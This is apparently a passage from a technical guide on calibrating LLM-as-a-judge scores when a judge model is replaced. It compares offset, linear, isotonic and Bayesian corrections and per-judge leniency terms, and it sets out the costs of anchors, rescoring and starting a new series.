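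Sunkavalli tested refitting against human scores. In each of 200 trials, the calibration used a few human-marked essays as anchors and was then applied to 400 others. The simplest method is an offset that brings the judge's average on the anchors to the human average. (Sunkavalli added these tests after the planned study, so they are exploratory.)

| Calibration | Anchors | Typical error, out of 1,000 |
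|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile map | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors gave nearly all the improvement an offset could provide. The remaining 160 points of error come mostly from disagreement about individual essays, which no offset can remove.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was much larger. Measured against human scores with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. An offset from 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised the share of essays it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still got 26% of the decisions wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make such decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

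Refitting did work well for comparing averages over time. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average. But a team would draw only one set of anchor essays, and the error was within 13 points in 95% of draws. With 30 anchors, this margin should be about 24 points, which is larger than the 19-point shift between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. So 30 anchors are enough to correct a large shift, but may add more error than they remove when the shift is small.

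If a team also corrects for length, it should refit the length coefficient before the offset, or fit both together. If the new length correction lowers scores by 0.2 on average, an offset fitted to the uncorrected scores would leave the final average 0.2 too low.

### How many labels each kind of correction needs

An offset requires estimating one number, a straight line two, and a monotone map, such as the equipercentile or isotonic one, a whole curve. A more flexible correction can in principle repair more, but it can also fit the noise in a small anchor set, which is probably why the equipercentile map did worse than a plain offset in Sunkavalli's tests.

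Even a straight-line correction can fail if the anchors cover too little of the scale. Gemma 3 had given all of Zhang and Yang's anchors scores between 6 and 8. A line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5, so it multiplied every score difference in the wider pool by 2.5. This made the average gap between the two versions more than 13 times as large as it was without correction. Fitting the line to 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool avoided this increase, but it removed at least two-thirds of the average gap in only 23% of draws. For Qwen, where the shift was more uniform, 80 proposals were enough to do so in 77% of draws.

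The next table shows how well several conversions, each fitted on 40 anchors, predicted the new version's score for individual proposals. Lower is better.

| Conversion from old scores to new | Average error, Qwen | Average error, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| Offset | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| Straight line | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Isotonic map | 0.85 | 1.37 |

For Gemma, every conversion was worse than leaving the old scores alone. For Qwen, the straight-line conversion helped by less than 3%, and the offset made things slightly worse even though Qwen's average had shifted. A team should therefore keep some anchors out of the fit and check that the correction works better on them than no correction.

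These conversions need no human labels, because they translate one judge's scores into another's. Matching human scores does require labels, and Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, asks how many. The study compares a Bayesian straight line with a neural network that can learn any smooth curve. The Bayesian version assumes that

human score = α + β · (judge's score) + random error

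and starts from the expectation that the judge is roughly right, with α near 0 and β near 1. The anchors then move the estimates away from these values. The method also gives a range of uncertainty for each corrected score. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 anchors per judge and grading criterion, and expects little gain beyond the first 30 to 50.

| Correction | Average error with 100 anchors | Average error with 1,500 anchors |
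|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Bayesian straight line | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The straight line stopped improving beyond 100 anchors, while the network kept improving with more. With only 100 anchors, the network reproduced the overall spread of scores less well than the line did, and Morandi recommends the network only for teams with about 1,000 anchors or more.

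The figures are weak evidence about real judges. Morandi simulated the judge with a formula and used GPT-4's ratings in place of human scores. The formula included a curve that no straight line can fit, so the network's advantage was partly built into the simulation. The straight line's early levelling-off is more believable, since Sunkavalli found much the same with real judges and human scores.

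Morandi also treats a slope β below about 0.3 as a warning that the judge's scores hardly follow the human ones. The team should then look at the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores. But the slope depends on how widely each set of scores is spread, as well as on how closely they correlate. If a judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.6 but vary twice as much, the slope is 0.3, even though a correction would improve the scores a lot. Checking the correlation as well as the slope avoids rejecting such a judge.

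Starting the Bayesian method from the old judge's α and β, instead of from "roughly right", would pull the new judge's correction towards the old one when there are few anchors. The team would then be relying on stale parameters again.

### A leniency term for each judge

Benchmarks that expect several judges can include the offset in their scoring formula. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, describe a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta that does this with five judges. For each answer, the log-odds of the judge's score are

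a · (θ − b) + γ + random error

Here θ is the ability of the model that wrote the answer, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, and γ is the judge's leniency. The five values of γ add up to zero, so a judge with a positive γ is more lenient than the panel's average.

Patel and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 53 model configurations, each graded by all five judges. Anyone can then grade a new model with one of the five judges, subtract that judge's γ, and place the model within three ranks of where the full panel would put it.

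A sixth judge can't be added directly, because its γ is unknown. If a new judge gives a new model high scores, the model may be strong or the judge lenient, and the formula fits both explanations equally well. The new judge first has to grade answers from models whose θ is already known, which leaves γ as the only unknown. Patel and colleagues say this means rescoring the item bank. Since γ is a single number, a sample of the saved answers might be enough, but they didn't test this.

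Two of the five judges, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, come from the same product line. γ is +0.560 for the older model and −0.296 for the newer one, so we can work out what happens if a team updates the judge but keeps the old γ.

| Judge and correction | Average error in θ |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, own γ | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, own γ | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, no correction | −0.15 |
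| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash's γ | −0.46 |

The last row follows from the published figures, though Patel and colleagues didn't report it. Correcting with the stale γ produces three times as much error as using no correction. An error of −0.46 would move Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, from fifth place on the leaderboard to fourteenth.

One offset per judge works better here than it did for Gemma's research proposals, probably because θ averages over hundreds of problems and disagreements about single answers mostly cancel out. For most problems the judges also check specific criteria, such as whether the answer gives a length of 12 metres, which leaves less room for subjective judgment. But all the scores come from AI judges, so a γ of zero only means average leniency for this panel, and people might find the whole panel too lenient or too harsh.

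### What it costs

In the study of anchor monitoring, Li paid $0.00156 for each call to the stronger judge, with about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) This is consistent with prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The last column of the table adds the cost, at those prices, of 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. Providers usually charge for reasoning as output.

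| Job | Calls | Cost at Li's price | With 1,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 200 anchors once | 200 | $0.31 | $2.71 |
| Run Zhang and Yang's test as they did for GPT | 288 | $0.45 | $3.91 |
| Measure a flip rate on 325 pairs | 650 | $1.01 | $8.81 |
| Judge 100 systems on 805 prompts | 80,500 | $126 | $1,092 |
| The same, in both orders | 161,000 | $251 | $2,183 |

The third column is too low for judges that always reason before they answer, because 30 output tokens leave no room for reasoning. The pairwise jobs would also cost more than shown, since a prompt with two full answers is often longer than 600 tokens. For comparison, the 110,571 calls in Sunkavalli's study cost about $460, or 0.42 cents each. That is nearly three times Li's figure, even though replies were capped at 100 tokens.

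Long inputs raise the cost much further. If the judge has to read the full 100,000-token record of an AI agent's work, the input alone costs 20 cents. Scoring 200 such anchors would cost $40, and judging 35 agents on 250 software issues each would cost about $1,750.

Grading each criterion separately can also be expensive. Patel and colleagues use one call per criterion, so a single pass over the benchmark takes more than 4,000 calls. The five passes they make for each model configuration use about 20 million tokens, which would cost between $40 and $240 at the prices above, depending on how many of the tokens are output. Rescoring all 53 configurations to admit one new judge would cost roughly $2,000 to $13,000, although most of their judges are smaller models that should cost less.

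Human labels cost far more than judge calls on short answers. Morandi puts human rating at minutes per item. At five minutes each, one person needs about 17 hours to rate 200 anchors, and three people who each rate all 200 need 50 hours in total. The judge costs 31 cents, which is less than 2 cents for each hour the single rater works. Material that needs experts takes longer. Writing and reviewing each GIM problem, with its reference answer and grading criteria, took about 11 hours, so 200 would take one person more than a year.

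A team that already has labelled outputs for short answers has little financial reason to skip the refit, because the labels are the expensive part and it can reuse them with the next judge. For agent records, labelling and refitting are closer in cost, so it makes sense to choose fewer anchors with more care.

### Keeping the old judge, rescoring history or starting again

The new judge's scores still have to be connected to the old results. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the old judge, but only if its weights are open or the team trained it. Scores then stay comparable over time, but the team may be left with a weaker judge, as it would have been if it had kept Gemma 3 instead of moving to Gemma 4. A frozen judge can also lose accuracy as candidates improve, as Singh and colleagues found for fine-tuned judges. Keeping the old judge makes most sense for finishing a comparison already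 under way.

Rescoring history means having the new judge grade all the saved outputs again. This removes the break in the series without a conversion formula, and it is the only one of the three options that scores every candidate with the better judge. Rescoring a leaderboard the size of AlpacaEval costs $126, so this should be the usual choice for short answers. However, it requires the original outputs and changes published results, so the old scores should stay on record next to the new ones.

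A team that can't afford to rescore everything can rescore part of it. In a simulation with the Qwen judges, Zhang and Yang tried to reproduce the shortlist that the new judge would choose from the whole pool. The old scores alone reproduced 78% of it. Combining them with new scores for 80 to 150 proposals raised that to between 90% and 94%. For a team with a pass mark, the outputs that scored close to it are the obvious ones to rescore first.

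Starting a new series is the right choice if the old outputs are gone, if they are so long that judging them again would be too expensive, or if the ranks changed so much that no conversion would be meaningful. It works best with an overlap period in which both judges score everything, so that readers can see the size of the break.

The team can join the two series by adding the average difference from the overlap to all later scores, but the errors build up if it does this at every update. Suppose each link is accurate to within 13 points, as with Sunkavalli's 100 essays, and the team uses fresh essays each time. After four updates, the margin of error between the first judge and the latest is about 26 points. Calibrating each judge directly to human scores keeps the margin from growing, because no link depends on the one before.
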